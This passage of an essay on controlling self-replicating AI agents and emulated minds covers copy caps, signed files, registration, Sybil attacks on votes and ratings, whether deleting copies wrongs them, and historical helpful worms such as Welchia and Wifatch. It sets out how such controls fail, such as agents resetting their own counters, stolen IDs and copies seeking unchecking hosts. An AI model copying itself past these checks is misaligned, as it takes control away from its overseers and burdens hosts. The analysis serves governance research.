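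A digital signature is a similar tool for software: a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If one character of a signed file changes, the signature no longer matches, and the host can refuse to run the copy. This check would catch a generation counter lost in copying. Signing doesn't help if the host never checks the signature, or if the key's owner signs a bad version.

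Signing is harder to apply to an agent's memory, which changes every day. An owner could sign the instructions and leave the memory unsigned, but Anthropic's test with inherited notes suggests that copies could then inherit many changes through the memory. The owner could instead start each copy with the original files and no later memories, but a copied bookkeeping agent would then have to learn every client's accounts again.

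Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" only if its design prevents it from surviving mutation or evolving, and it doesn't compete with living things for resources. An agent that learns from its work and passes on what it has learned fails the first condition. The nearest workable substitute may be to keep the instructions in one central file that every copy reads. This prevents the copies' instructions from drifting apart, but a mistake in the file reaches every copy at once.

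### Identity: registering agents and lineages

Most of these limits rely on someone knowing which agents exist. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to an agent, its user, its developer and the company that deploys it. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, would give an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. This suits self-replicating agents because each copy would have its own ID. Chan thinks IDs are most warranted where an AI system can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to the process IDs that an operating system uses to monitor individual programs and restrict their resources.

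Counting the copies in a lineage requires the record to name each copy's parent as well. An investigator who catches one copy committing fraud could then trace that copy back to the person who started the lineage, and find other copies that might have the same fault. The Foresight guidelines call for audit trails, which are much the same kind of record.

The record also has to work across hosts. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are meaningful only within one provider's domain, from global ones. With only local identifiers, an agent that had used up its allowance at one host could start again at another.

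*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points to the EU's existing registration duty for providers of certain high-risk AI systems as a first step. It also describes Werbach's proposal for several tiers of registration, modelled on corporate law. The lowest tier would give an agent a unique identifier. Registration need not make the owner's identity public. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a cryptographic check confirms that a real person is behind an agent without revealing who it is.

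An unregistered copy with a stolen ID looks like a registered one. David Brin, a science-fiction writer who wrote *AIlien Minds* (2026), doubts that guardrails alone can stop AI systems from reproducing. He has proposed that each AI have a single registered physical seat. The seat could work like a company's registered office, where a customer can check the agent's identity and a court can find it. A thief who copied the agent's files would still lack the hardware at the seat.

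*SAGA* (2025), a security design for networks of agents, ties each agent to its user and to one of the user's devices. The provider registers an agent only if its ID and address details are unique. A copy on another machine would need its own registration.

A seat can locate an agent's identity but not all of its computation, because, as Arbel and colleagues note, a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world. Seats limit the number of agents only if they are scarce or expensive, and they would be neither if a cheap television box could serve as one. A seat would be much more serious for an emulated person than a registered office is for a company, because whoever controlled the hardware might have great power over her.

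### Comparing the limits

| Limit | What it binds | Who enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement | Where copies run | Hosts | Agent files leave as ordinary text |
| Dependence | What copies need | The supplier | Copies find a substitute |
| Generation counter | Depth of a lineage | Hosts that store the counter | One copy loses or resets it |
| Lineage allowance | Number of copies in a lineage | A registry | Many people start lineages of one kind |
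| Minimum interval | Speed of growth | Hosts | Growth continues, only later |
| Charge per copy | Profit from copying | Tax authorities | Owners hide copies, or copying still pays |
| Minimum endowment | Number of poor copies | Banks or a registry | The same money endows several copies |
| Signed files | Inherited changes | Hosts | Unsigned notes carry the changes |
| Registration or physical seat | Who answers for a copy | A registry, hosts and payment services | Someone steals an ID or registers on another's behalf |

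None of these limits is reliable if the agent keeps the record. Jacobstein recommends layers of redundant controls, and notes that Freitas and Merkle list 137 design properties of replicators, each of which could serve as a control point. For agents that can edit their own files, having different parties control the layers probably matters more than having many layers. If the host keeps a counter and the bank holds an endowment, the two controls would have to fail separately, whereas a single failure might defeat two counters in the same file.

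### Whether limits bind only the compliant

Limits of this kind may mostly hold back the people who obey them. Jacobstein makes this argument about bans, saying that a 99.99% effective ban leaves the technology to the 0.01% who evade it. He adds that people will ignore rules they find too strict, and that countries that follow such rules could fall behind those that don't.

Replication makes the argument stronger, because a single rule-breaker can multiply. Suppose 9,999 lineages keep to a cap of 100 copies each, for a total of 999,900. Another lineage ignores the cap, starts from a single copy and grows by 10% a day. If nothing stops it, it will outnumber all the others combined in about 145 days.

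However, that lineage needs servers and money, and most suppliers can refuse unregistered copies. Arbel and colleagues point out that weights in a folder can't do anything until someone runs them. They expect a seller of computing power to prefer a registered A-corp to an "unbanked" copy, because a contract with the A-corp comes with legal protection.

Hosts don't have to refuse every unregistered copy to make a lineage shrink. If each copy leaves 1.1 successors on average, it is enough for refusals to prevent a little over 9% of the lineage's copying, provided that a copy refused by one host doesn't try another. If it does, refusals mainly push unregistered copies towards hosts that don't check registration, and the lineage can grow until it fills their servers. If such hosts own 2% of all servers, the lineage is still a much smaller problem than one that can use every server.

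Arbel and colleagues doubt that sellers will refuse often enough by choice. Some agents will present false credentials to people who don't know how to check them. Some sellers prefer anonymous customers, and others would rather not check carefully because checks cost money and may drive business away. A market also doesn't help people who never chose to deal with the agent, such as a pedestrian hit by a vehicle it was driving. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to carry credentials and businesses to verify them, perhaps at first only in areas such as finance and health care. They estimate that a check should take only 100 to 300 milliseconds.

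They also suggest that businesses which fail to verify an agent could share liability for the harm it does. This seems the most useful part of the proposal for controlling replicators, because a penalty on a copy with little money may deter nobody. Suppose that registering a copy costs $100, and that the authorities catch 5% of unregistered ones. Skipping registration then saves money on average unless the penalty exceeds $2,000, which a copy with $50 can't pay. A business that makes $10 from hosting each unregistered copy would lose money on average if its penalty were above $200 per copy, which it could probably pay.

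This leaves copies that run on hijacked devices, and so rent nothing, and copies that operate through a registered front. The woman could rent servers in her own name for someone else's agent. A host might notice that her account uses far more computing power than her five declared copies need, but many honest customers have heavy workloads too.

Strictness also affects how many people comply. Jacobstein cites the US National Institutes of Health's rules on recombinant DNA as a success because privately funded researchers voluntarily submitted their plans for review. The institutes relaxed the rules over time. According to Freitas and Merkle, the physicist Freeman Dyson thought the Foresight guidelines a bit too cautious but said they could be relaxed in the same way as experience accumulated. A cap on copies might likewise start low and rise if registered lineages cause little trouble. However,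 businesses may be less willing than those researchers to wait for looser rules if unregistered rivals are taking their customers.

Limits on copying therefore seem better suited to agents that displace others through honest business than to criminal ones. A bookkeeping agent with thousands of customers has registered accounts, a reputation and assets that a court can seize, so it would risk far more by exceeding a cap than a worm infecting a television box would.

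## Votes, benefits and rights when every copy counts

Suppose a lineage of bookkeeping agents registers every copy and grows only to its cap of 100. If an institution gives each agent one vote, one rating or one share of a fund, the lineage still gets 100 of them, while a rival that never copied itself gets one. Counting each person equally works partly because raising a new voter takes about two decades, so people can't gain votes in the next election by having children.

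### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists met this problem in networks where strangers' machines share work. Such a network may store a file on several machines so that one dishonest machine can't destroy it, but this fails if one party owns all the machines. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur gave the forging of multiple identities its name and proved that, without a trusted authority to verify identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

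A network with no such authority can set each newcomer a task that requires scarce resources, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest member can still pass as 50 members. If the network tests newcomers at different times, the attacker can reuse one machine for each test and pass as any number of members.

Asking members to vouch for newcomers doesn't stop an attacker from gaining many identities. Suppose an identity is admitted once ten members vouch for it, and 1,000 honest members test newcomers at different times. Even the weakest attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100 accepted identities. Once an attacker controls ten, it can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others.

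To prevent all this, members would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to run the tests simultaneously, and the number of members required to vouch for an identity would have to exceed the number of dishonest members. Douceur considered these conditions unachievable in a large network. He also noted that some networks implicitly depend on an authority. For example, a network that identifies machines by their internet addresses relies on whoever assigns those addresses. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which covers 90 papers that mention the problem, found no general solution.

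### Winning a vote and inflating a rating

Suppose a platform has 1,000 member agents, who vote on how to divide its server time. One member copies itself, which takes ten minutes, and then it and all its copies keep repeating the process. After ten rounds, or 100 minutes, the member and its copies have 1,024 votes against 999 for everyone else. If each new copy costs 5 cents to run until the vote, the majority costs about $51. Requiring a two-thirds majority would delay them by only one more round. The result would stand even if the copies shut down after the vote.

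Ratings are just as easy to inflate. An agent with 20 ratings that average two stars can raise its average to 4.7 with 180 five-star ratings from its copies. The platform could accept ratings only from paying customers, but copies can buy from one another, and the money stays in the lineage, apart from fees.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines feedback on AI agents in ERC-8004, a system that records their reputations on blockchains. On the Base blockchain, 770 feedback records included claimed proof of payment, and the study flagged 713 of them (92.6%) as Sybil feedback. The rate was almost the same for records with no evidence of a transaction. These payments were only claimed, so a system that checked them might do better, but it would still have to detect when copies had really paid each other.

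Statistics can mislead in a similar way, since a rich lineage that divides its wealth among 1,000 copies may look like 1,000 poor agents. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) proves that some protection against this has a drawback. A measure of inequality that doesn't depend on the scale of incomes and that nobody can manipulate with false identities must also be insensitive to population size.

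A replicator's copies really are many, unlike Douceur's attacker, which is one party pretending to be many. The 1,024 copies run on 1,024 servers, and each could solve its own puzzle. Whether each should count depends on why the institution counts individuals. If the purpose is to pool judgement, copies add little. When 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time, but 101 copies that have the same information and reason identically are still right only 60% of the time. If the purpose is to protect interests, 101 emulated people who think alike are not redundant, because each has a life at stake.

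Giving every agent its own ID doesn't stop one party from controlling many votes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a "Sybil swarm" in which one party directs many agents, each with a valid identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests binding each agent to a human principal, the person it acts for, and allowing each person at most one root credential. A platform could then see that 1,024 agents belong to one owner and give them a single vote. This seems right for agents that are tools, but it doesn't cover an emulated person who belongs to nobody.

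### Equal votes, equal support and free copying

The conflict is sharper when copies have their own interests. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider software minds whose welfare matters at least as much as a human's. With such minds in a society, it would be hard to uphold three widely accepted principles at once: that everyone gets an equal vote, gets equal support, and may reproduce freely.

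Suppose a society of 1,000 humans has a fund that pays out $20 million a year, or $20,000 each. A human needs $10,000 a year to live, and an emulated person needs $500. One emulated person joins on equal terms and starts copying herself. If the copying continues until the payment only just supports each copy, the fund will have 40,000 recipients who get $500 each, and 39,000 of them will be from her lineage. If the lineage doubles every ten minutes, this takes less than three hours. The humans can't live on $500, and the lineage has 97.5% of the votes, so it can also rewrite the rules on tax and property.

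Distributing the money where it does the most good would leave the humans worse off, because $500 supports a human for 18 days and an emulated person for a year.

If each copy paid more in tax than it received, copying would enlarge the fund and mean more support for everyone. But if copying drives pay down to the cost of running a copy, the copies have nothing left to tax, and the money would have to come from the owners of hardware and land. Human population growth could also exhaust a welfare system eventually, but *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that digital minds could multiply so much faster that limits on reproduction would be necessary in the short run instead of the very long run.

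*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the earlier paper conflates two ways in which digital minds might outweigh humans. A single mind might get far more well-being out of the same resources than any human could, or many ordinary minds might outweigh humans by their number. Copying produces only the second effect. None of the 39,000 has a stronger claim than a human, so someone who doubts that many small claims can together outweigh one person's livelihood may reject the transfer. That objection doesn't apply to votes, which elections are designed to add up.

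### What each solution gives up

The table lists several ways the same society could change its rules. The lineage has 39,000 members except where permits limit it to ten.

| Rule | Yearly payment to each human | Yearly payment to each lineage member | Lineage's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally and may copy freely | $500 | $500 | 97.5% |
| Permits limit the lineage to ten | $19,802 | $19,802 | 1% |
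| The lineage shares one payment and one vote | $19,980 | 51 cents | 0.1% |
| Only the original counts | $19,980 | $19,980 for the original, nothing for the rest | 0.1% |

Limiting reproduction lets a society keep equal votes and equal support for everyone who exists. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by imagining that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would then probably require permits, or a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. If a limit would be acceptable for humans with this ability, it may be acceptable for digital minds too.

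Requiring a bond for each copy protects the benefit fund better than it protects elections. At a 5% return, a $10,000 bond would cover a copy's $500 annual benefit, much as an endowment rule would. But someone with $10 million could post bonds for 1,000 copies and create as many voters as there are humans. Permits can cap the number of voters directly, but only if the authorities can find unlicensed copies.

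Dividing one vote among a lineage removes the political reason to copy, and it would also work for human clones. But it gives up equality between individuals. Two copies who separated 30 years ago may have different jobs, friends and politics, but each would have only half a vote. The rule also creates bad incentives. Each copy's share of the vote grows when a sibling dies, and an enemy could dilute a woman's vote by stealing her files and copying her. The law would have to exclude copies made without consent, at least when calculating her share.

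Bostrom and Shulman suggest a narrower version, in which copies made through illegal mass replication would have less political power than similar minds. This would reduce the reward for breaking the rules, but it would penalise copies for something their maker did.

Sharing one income has the same problem in a harsher form. It stops parents from passing the cost of copying to everyone else, but a copy that can't find work gets 51 cents a year because of a decision it didn't make. A society could avoid this by requiring the parent to provide for each copy first, but that would again limit reproduction.

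Counting only the original is simple when copies are tools, since no agent loses anything it cares about. If the copies are emulated people, 38,999 people live under laws they can't influence. Calling one of them the original may also be arbitrary, because after an exact fork both people remember the same childhood.

Some people would prefer to reserve political power for humans, however many digital minds there are. Shulman and Bostrom point out that states already treat their citizens more generously than poorer foreigners, but also that people once used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other human groups. They propose a compromise on resources, since humans could do extremely well with 0.01% of the total if digital minds make the world vastly richer. It would be difficult to make a large majority of digital minds honour the agreement, so they suggest creating minds that want to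 uphold it, though they recognise that engineering someone's preferences to secure their consent may be wrong.

### Personhood credentials

An institution that means to count only humans can try to do so without examining their agents. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) analyses digital credentials that let people show a service that they are real people without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government agency, checks that an applicant is human and hasn't already received a credential from it. At some point this involves a physical step that software can't do, such as appearing in person to get a passport.

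When a credential holder joins a service, a cryptographic proof shows that their credential is valid without revealing which one it is. The holder gets a pseudonym that works only on that service. The service can refuse the holder a second account, but neither the service nor the issuer can link the holder's activity across services, even if the two work together. The holder can also let agents act under the credential, and the service can see when several agents act for the same holder.

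In the platform vote, the lineage's 1,024 copies would have no credentials of their own, so their owner would have only one vote. To win, the owner would have to persuade or pay about 500 other people, which would probably cost much more than $51. Public consultations need a similar safeguard. According to Adler and colleagues, bots generated nearly 18 million comments in a 2017 American consultation on internet regulation.

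The count is exact only if everyone uses the same issuer, which would give that issuer great power. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. That limits fake accounts but isn't accurate enough for a close election. If a service accepts five issuers, 200 people with five credentials each can outvote 800 people with one each.

Credentials could also exclude people who are entitled to take part. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create false ones. The credential protects privacy only where people use it, so websites can still track users in other ways, and a dishonest service could falsely claim to need a photograph of a user's passport. Even people who trust the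 cryptography may speak less freely if they fear that someone will connect their words to their name.

Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being and take no position on whether AI systems could be moral or legal persons. Their credential would therefore exclude an emulated person, however strong her claim to a vote. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that tests based on bodies or social ties don't transfer to AI agents, and that no current standard ensures that AI voters are distinct. It mentions collateral as one possible basis for identity. Requiring a deposit for each vote would discourage making copies to gain votes, but it would also give rich lineages more votes.

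### Whether preventing a copy harms anyone

If agents have no interests, none of these rules can wrong them, though some may cost their owners money. Bostrom and Shulman think it isn't obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree. *Digital Minds* notes that the designs that produce consciousness may have little commercial value. An agent's wish to copy itself doesn't prove that it has interests, because on many views a system can pursue a goal without anything mattering to it.

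Suppose a host refuses to let an emulated translator start a copy who would have had a good life. On a "person-affecting" view, which holds that morality concerns benefits and harms to particular people, the refusal doesn't harm the copy, because the copy never exists. This is the best argument for preferring to prevent copies rather than remove them. It also fits most people's view that contraception doesn't injure the child who never existed.

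The opposing argument is that good lives make the world better, so preventing a billion of them could be an enormous loss. Shulman and Bostrom add that a strict person-affecting view would implausibly give people no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They favour giving some weight to both positions. But a society can have a reason to create good lives without having to create them as fast as possible, and a slower start may leave more room to correct mistakes.

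Personal identity complicates the person-affecting argument. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. If the translator and her copy would both be her, the refusal takes something from a person who already exists, which may be the chance to spend a month with her dying father and finish a book in the same month.

Almost any view that gives copies moral weight supports preventing miserable ones. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, so copying a mind that suffers would multiply the suffering. They also warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". Each copy might consent to its terms, as Hanson's lawyers do, but Bostrom and Shulman don't think consent is a reliable safeguard. A minimum standard of living for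 copies therefore seems easier to defend than a general ban on copying.

### Whether deleting a copy is worse than preventing one

Deleting a running copy can harm it, if it has interests. It may have plans and friends, and it may want to continue. The person-affecting view permits preventing a copy from being made, but this permission does not extend to deleting a copy that already exists. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that dying young may be an especially serious loss for a mind that could live for a very long time.

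The other side can argue that deletion matters less when a near-identical instance survives. If a copy has run for five minutes, deleting it destroys five minutes of memories, while the projects and relationships it shared with the original continue. This argument weakens as the copies' lives diverge, and it fails if someone deletes the whole lineage. It also assumes that what matters is the survival of a character and its memories, which may not console the copy facing deletion.

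*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too anthropomorphic and adapts human rights to beings that may not fit the categories behind those rights. This may be true of deletion, because a right to life assumes that one can say where one individual ends and another begins. Bostrom and Shulman partly answer the objection by suggesting that related instances could hold some rights and responsibilities collectively.

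They also recommend saving a system's full state when an instance ends, so that someone could revive it later, and suggest that spending about 0.1% of the system's running cost on this might be reasonable. Copies made of agent files are very cheap to store. A million copies of 50 kilobytes each fit in 50 gigabytes, though someone would also have to preserve the model they ran on. A stored copy gains nothing unless someone restarts it, but storing it keeps the decision to end it reversible. Defenders could store a worm's files too, provided that nobody could run them by accident.

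If every running copy had an absolute right to keep running, a lineage could gain by copying itself as fast as possible before anyone stopped it. Pausing unlawful copies removes much of that advantage without destroying them.

### Whether reproductive freedom carries over

Governments that interfere with human reproduction have to control people's bodies or their most intimate choices, and they have often abused this power. Refusing to rent a server to a copy is much less invasive. A copy is also an adult from the start, able to work, trade and vote, and a firm that makes copies for profit may lack a parent's concern for them. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must adapt reproductive freedom to digital minds, much as campaign finance laws may limit the free speech of billionaires.

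An opponent of limits could answer that leaving a descendant may matter as much to an emulated person as to anyone else. The two authors propose that beings with the same functioning and experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Their principles allow different rules where copying has different effects. It seems to follow that a society could limit how quickly an emulated person copies herself, but would need a much better reason to forbid her a single copy when her human neighbour is allowed to have three children.

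A right not to be copied looks stronger than a right to copy. Bostrom and Shulman compare the piracy of digital minds to kidnapping and human trafficking, because the thief can put the stolen mind to work. A host would protect the original from this by checking for her consent, but might not if it checked only for a valid permit.

If a society can't tell whether an agent has interests, it could store the agent's files instead of deleting them, and would lose little if the agent turned out to have none. Giving the agent a vote because it might have interests would be riskier, since if it has none, whoever decides how many copies to make controls their votes.

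## The case for well-behaved replicators that supply standard services

A society that gives copies no votes may still want a great many of them at work. Suppose an agent repairs broken websites, and it starts new copies of itself wherever repairs are piling up. Supporters could make five claims for such an agent:

- identical copies give identical service, so inspecting one vouches for all;
- supply follows demand without a planner;
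- the service survives the loss of any copy;
- prices fall towards the cost of running a copy;
- other agents can leave routine work to it and specialise.

The same claims could apply to translation, record-keeping and security patching.

Testing one copy of an agent could save a lot of testing on the others. If a repair agent completes 3,000 varied test jobs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one such job in 1,000. That result covers every copy that gets similar jobs, whereas testing 100 different agents to the same standard would take 300,000 jobs. But a bookkeeping agent that remembers its clients soon differs from the copy the tester saw, so the saving is largest for services that need little memory.

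Supply can follow demand through a simple rule. Each copy starts another when it has more than an hour of work waiting, and shuts down after a day without any. If a faulty update breaks thousands of websites, the number of copies rises that morning and falls by the end of the week, without anyone having to forecast demand. Spare copies also keep the service running when others fail. If each copy is down 5% of the time, and they fail independently, all three copies in a group of three are down only one hour in 8,000.

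Copying lowers the price of a service for the same reason it lowered pay in Hanson's example of the copied lawyers, but only if rival suppliers can copy too. The owner of the only good repair agent could limit the number of copies and charge more. Buying services also lets agents specialise. An agent that spends a third of its time on repairs and bookkeeping could do 50% more of its main work if it bought those services, though whether it gains overall depends on their price.

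None of this helps a host whose machine the agent uses without asking. A well-behaved replicator therefore needs the host's consent before a copy starts, and firm limits on computing time, memory and network traffic. Someone with authority must be able to stop every copy, and each copy must state truthfully what it is and who answers for it. Programmers tried to build helpful replicators long before language models, and their results show which of these conditions matter in practice.

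### The Xerox worms

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where a local network linked more than 100 computers that mostly sat idle at night. A worm was a program made of several segments, each running on a different machine. A segment queried other machines until it found an idle one, then had it restart and load a copy of the worm. The segments then exchanged status reports, and if one disappeared, the others found a replacement.

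Several features of the arrangement protected the machines' users. A machine could be restarted over the network only if it accepted the request. The worms contained no software for writing to a local disk, which protected any files a user had left there. Anyone could reclaim a machine by restarting it.

The worms also did useful work. One displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another was an alarm clock that telephoned people at times they chose, and each segment of the worm held the full list of calls so that none would be lost if one machine failed. A third tested network connections between pairs of machines, on as many as 120 machines. Starting that test by hand would have been very awkward.

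One night, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and by morning dozens of machines had crashed. If someone restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself and crashed the machine again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted as it moved, so it could still spread but no longer run. Some machines were in locked rooms, where nobody could switch them off. The two had built in an emergency message to stop every worm. It worked, but it left 100 dead machines around the building for people to restart.

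A worm could also grow too large without any corruption. If someone disconnected the network cable in the middle, each segment of a two-segment worm could lose contact with the other and start a replacement. Reconnecting the cable then left two worms instead of one. The researchers added more error checks and a separate program that watched the network and could shrink or stop a worm that grew past its limit.

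The virus researcher Bontchev says in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* that the crashes forced an end to the experiments. The experimenters' own paper says later worms ran flawlessly until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month. Their paper seems the better source, since they ran the worms. The trial is encouraging, though the conditions were unusually favourable: one employer, one building, nearly identical computers, and users who could complain in person.

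### Cohen's maintenance viruses

Fred Cohen, who gave the computer virus its first formal definition, argued for useful viruses in a 1991 paper, *A Case for Benevolent Viruses*. His main example, according to USC Viterbi, was a maintenance virus that would delete old files, free disk space and check for errors, work that a system administrator would otherwise do by hand. He also wrote two bill-collection programs. According to IT World Canada's *Viruses*, he reasoned that a program could send a copy of itself to each database instead of having one central program send requests to them all.

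Cohen designed his maintenance virus to meet some of the conditions for good behaviour. According to Bontchev, it runs only on machines where the user has placed a particular file to invite it, and removing the file shuts it down. Each copy records how much work it has done, and copies that do too little shut down automatically, which keeps the number of copies close to what the network needs.

Bontchev still counts it as a failure. The virus checked only the invitation's name, so it couldn't tell a genuine one from a forgery, and an attacker could easily rewrite the virus to do harm. More importantly, most computers already ran a scheduled program that deleted old files, so sending copies of the virus around the network to do the same job added traffic and risk without any benefit.

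Cohen persuaded few of his colleagues. Anti-malware researchers generally find the idea distasteful, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Worms and Leeches* (2008). Cohen offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus, but *Are There Good Viruses?* reports that he hadn't paid it. The unclaimed prize is weak evidence, since $1,000 is a small reward for a risky project, but it is consistent with Bontchev's complaint that ordinary programs already did these jobs.

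### Worms that repaired machines without asking

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. A second worm, Welchia, entered computers, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch for the flaw, installed it and restarted the machine, as Naraine reported in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (2003). This service was in demand, since some organisations would need months to patch all their machines, according to Vincent Weafer of the security company Symantec.

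The Welchia worm scanned for new machines so heavily that its traffic swamped company networks and made important servers unreachable. Symantec raised the worm's threat rating from level 2 to level 4. Installing the patch didn't fully protect a company, because Welchia could also get in through a second flaw. Defenders had no way to recall it, so administrators had to clean machines one desktop at a time.

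The US Navy had kept the Blaster worm out by updating its antivirus software. It was still testing Microsoft's patch, because earlier patches had caused problems, and planned to install it that week. Then Welchia, a worm meant to help, brought web services on 50,000 of the Navy's computers to a near standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Welchia therefore did more damage to this network than Blaster did. The officer in charge said afterwards that he would have installed the patch sooner if he had known, so Welchia's creators were arguably right about the urgency, but they could not have known what else a sudden installation might break.

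The damage went well beyond the Navy. Pearson (2003), in *Urgent*, relayed reports of serious disruption at several universities, some of which temporarily blocked the type of traffic that Welchia generated. Internet News' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* reported that the worm severely slowed normal communications at the US State Department. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, thought the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

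That goes a little too far on this evidence alone, because a worm that searched slowly might not have clogged anything. Linux.Wifatch is a better test of whether an uninvited repair worm can behave well. According to Symantec (2015), a security researcher discovered it in 2014 when he noticed unfamiliar programs running on his home router. It had joined his router to a network of infected devices that eventually numbered in the tens of thousands. SecurityWeek reports that it scanned each device for known malware and turned off Telnet, an old remote-login service, to keep other intruders out.

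Wifatch's copies sent each other updates on new threats. HotHardware's *Avenger Protector Linux.Wifatch Virus Hacks Your Router, Fends Off Malware Strikes* reports that Mario Ballano of Symantec found no attack code in it, and that every built-in routine he saw appeared to make the device safer. A group calling itself the White Team later published the source code and said it had written Wifatch partly to learn. Nobody seems to have reported that Wifatch caused a disaster like the Navy's.

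Even so, the router's owner had to investigate his device to find out what it was running. The same network could have carried out large attacks, and owners could rely only on the good intentions of an anonymous group. People could learn what Wifatch did from its published code, but only after it had spread. In *Benevolent Worms*, Schneier (2008) objects to this kind of patching however well it works, because it uses technology to force a decision on people instead of persuading them. He accepts that patching other people's machines is good if they agree to it.

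An insecure router can harm strangers, and an owner who never updates it imposes that risk on them without their consent. This might justify a law that lets an internet provider disconnect the router or require a repair, but it doesn't justify letting any group with a worm decide which machines to enter.

### Which objections consent and recall would answer

Bontchev asked members of an online forum on computer viruses why they disliked the idea of a beneficial one, then grouped their reasons into twelve objections in a paper for a 1994 conference. Consent and recall address some of these objections much better than others.

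| Objection | Would consent or recall answer it? |
|---|---|
| The author can't control where copies go | Consent would, if copies start only where a host has invited them |
| Antivirus programs can't tell good copies from bad | No. Copies need a signature that other programs can check |
| Copies waste resources | Consent helps if the host knows the cost and can enforce a limit |
| The author can't withdraw a faulty version | Recall would, if it reaches every copy |
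| Copies clash with the host's other programs | Consent helps, since the host can check beforehand |
| An ordinary program could do the same job | No |
| Copies change people's data without permission | Consent would |
| Software makers refuse to support programs that a virus has changed | No. Copies have to leave other programs alone |
| Attackers can turn a good copy into a carrier for harmful code | No. Copies need signatures here too |
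| Irresponsible authors use "good" viruses as an excuse | No |
| Users lose trust in their machines | Both help |
| The word "virus" puts people off | No, though another name might |

Bontchev prefers that a host consent to replicators by sending a standing invitation in advance, because stopping to ask for permission can be dangerous. He imagines a hospital computer that controls life-critical equipment. If a replicator stops an urgent program to request permission and nobody is there to answer, the patient could die.

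In his design, a company publishes a useful replicator and signs the announcement with its digital key. An administrator who wants it posts a signed invitation that names the program and the machine. The nearest site that stores such programs sends a copy, which proves its identity before the machine runs it. No program can install without a valid invitation. Signatures also protect the recall mechanism, because an attacker who could forge a stop message could shut down a service that people depend on.

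Consent also has to come from the people the replicator burdens. A later paper from the security company ESET suggests checking government malware against the same list of objections. It distinguishes viruses that do something widely seen as beneficial from "righteous malware", which benefits whoever deploys it and harms the target. A translation agent with thousands of happy customers would be closer to righteous malware if it ran on other people's computers without their knowledge.

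The remaining difficulty is finding a job that a replicator does better than an ordinary program. Bontchev's best example is updating antivirus software on a large company's network. If a technician takes 15 minutes to update each computer, updating 3,000 takes 750 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. A new version comes out every month. He describes a program that checks each computer when it logs in and offers to copy the latest version onto it. A user who refuses can't join the network, which seems fair because the company owns it.

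Bontchev counts the package as a virus under Cohen's broad definition because it copies parts of itself to other machines. WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) agrees that he made a strong case, and says antivirus updating now works in much the same way. But Bontchev adds that the ordinary computers don't need the part of the package that does the copying. Copies without that part can't make further copies, so they aren't self-replicating in the stricter sense. The most successful helpful replicator on his list uses fewer resources because most of its copies can't replicate.

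### Services that multiply with demand

Researchers studying "digital ecosystems" have designed networks in which services spread to the places that use them. *Self-Organisation of Evolving Agent Populations in Digital Ecosystems* (Briscoe and De Wilde, 2012) describes one for small and medium-sized firms. Each firm's "habitat" on the network holds agents that represent services. An agent consists of a program and a description of what the program does.

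Suppose an exporter needs software that translates invoices and files them, and submits a description of it. The exporter's habitat combines the agents it holds, scores the combinations by how closely their descriptions match the request, and breeds better ones over many generations. Once the exporter runs the result, that combination can move to other habitats where it may be useful. Habitats that exchange agents successfully become more strongly linked, so another exporter with similar needs may find a good solution already nearby.

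This design comes close to supplying services without a planner, and it saves firms from solving the same problem repeatedly. But it loses part of the benefit of standard service, because a tester can inspect the translation agent and the filing agent without checking every combination in which they appear. The score is also only as reliable as the descriptions, so a poor agent with a well-written description could score well until someone ran it. The habitats do most of the copying, so if each firm controlled its own habitat, the copies would largely be host-made.

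Hanson's emulated workers offer a more personal kind of standard service. All the copies of one worker form a clan, which can build a shared reputation, as he pointed out for contract lawyers. If clients want to see 50 well-handled cases before they trust a new lawyer, a lawyer working alone has to find 50 clients willing to take a chance, while a clan of 100 needs only 50 such clients in total. Similarly, a clan can pay to train one member and then copy her, as long as the work doesn't depend on what each copy learns later.

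A shared reputation also gives the clan a reason to supervise its members. Suppose one copy can make $1,000 by cheating a client, and the scandal costs each of the 100 copies $50. The scandal costs the clan $5,000, but the copy who cheated still gains $950. The clan therefore needs some way to punish her, such as refusing to vouch for her.

### Replicators that support themselves

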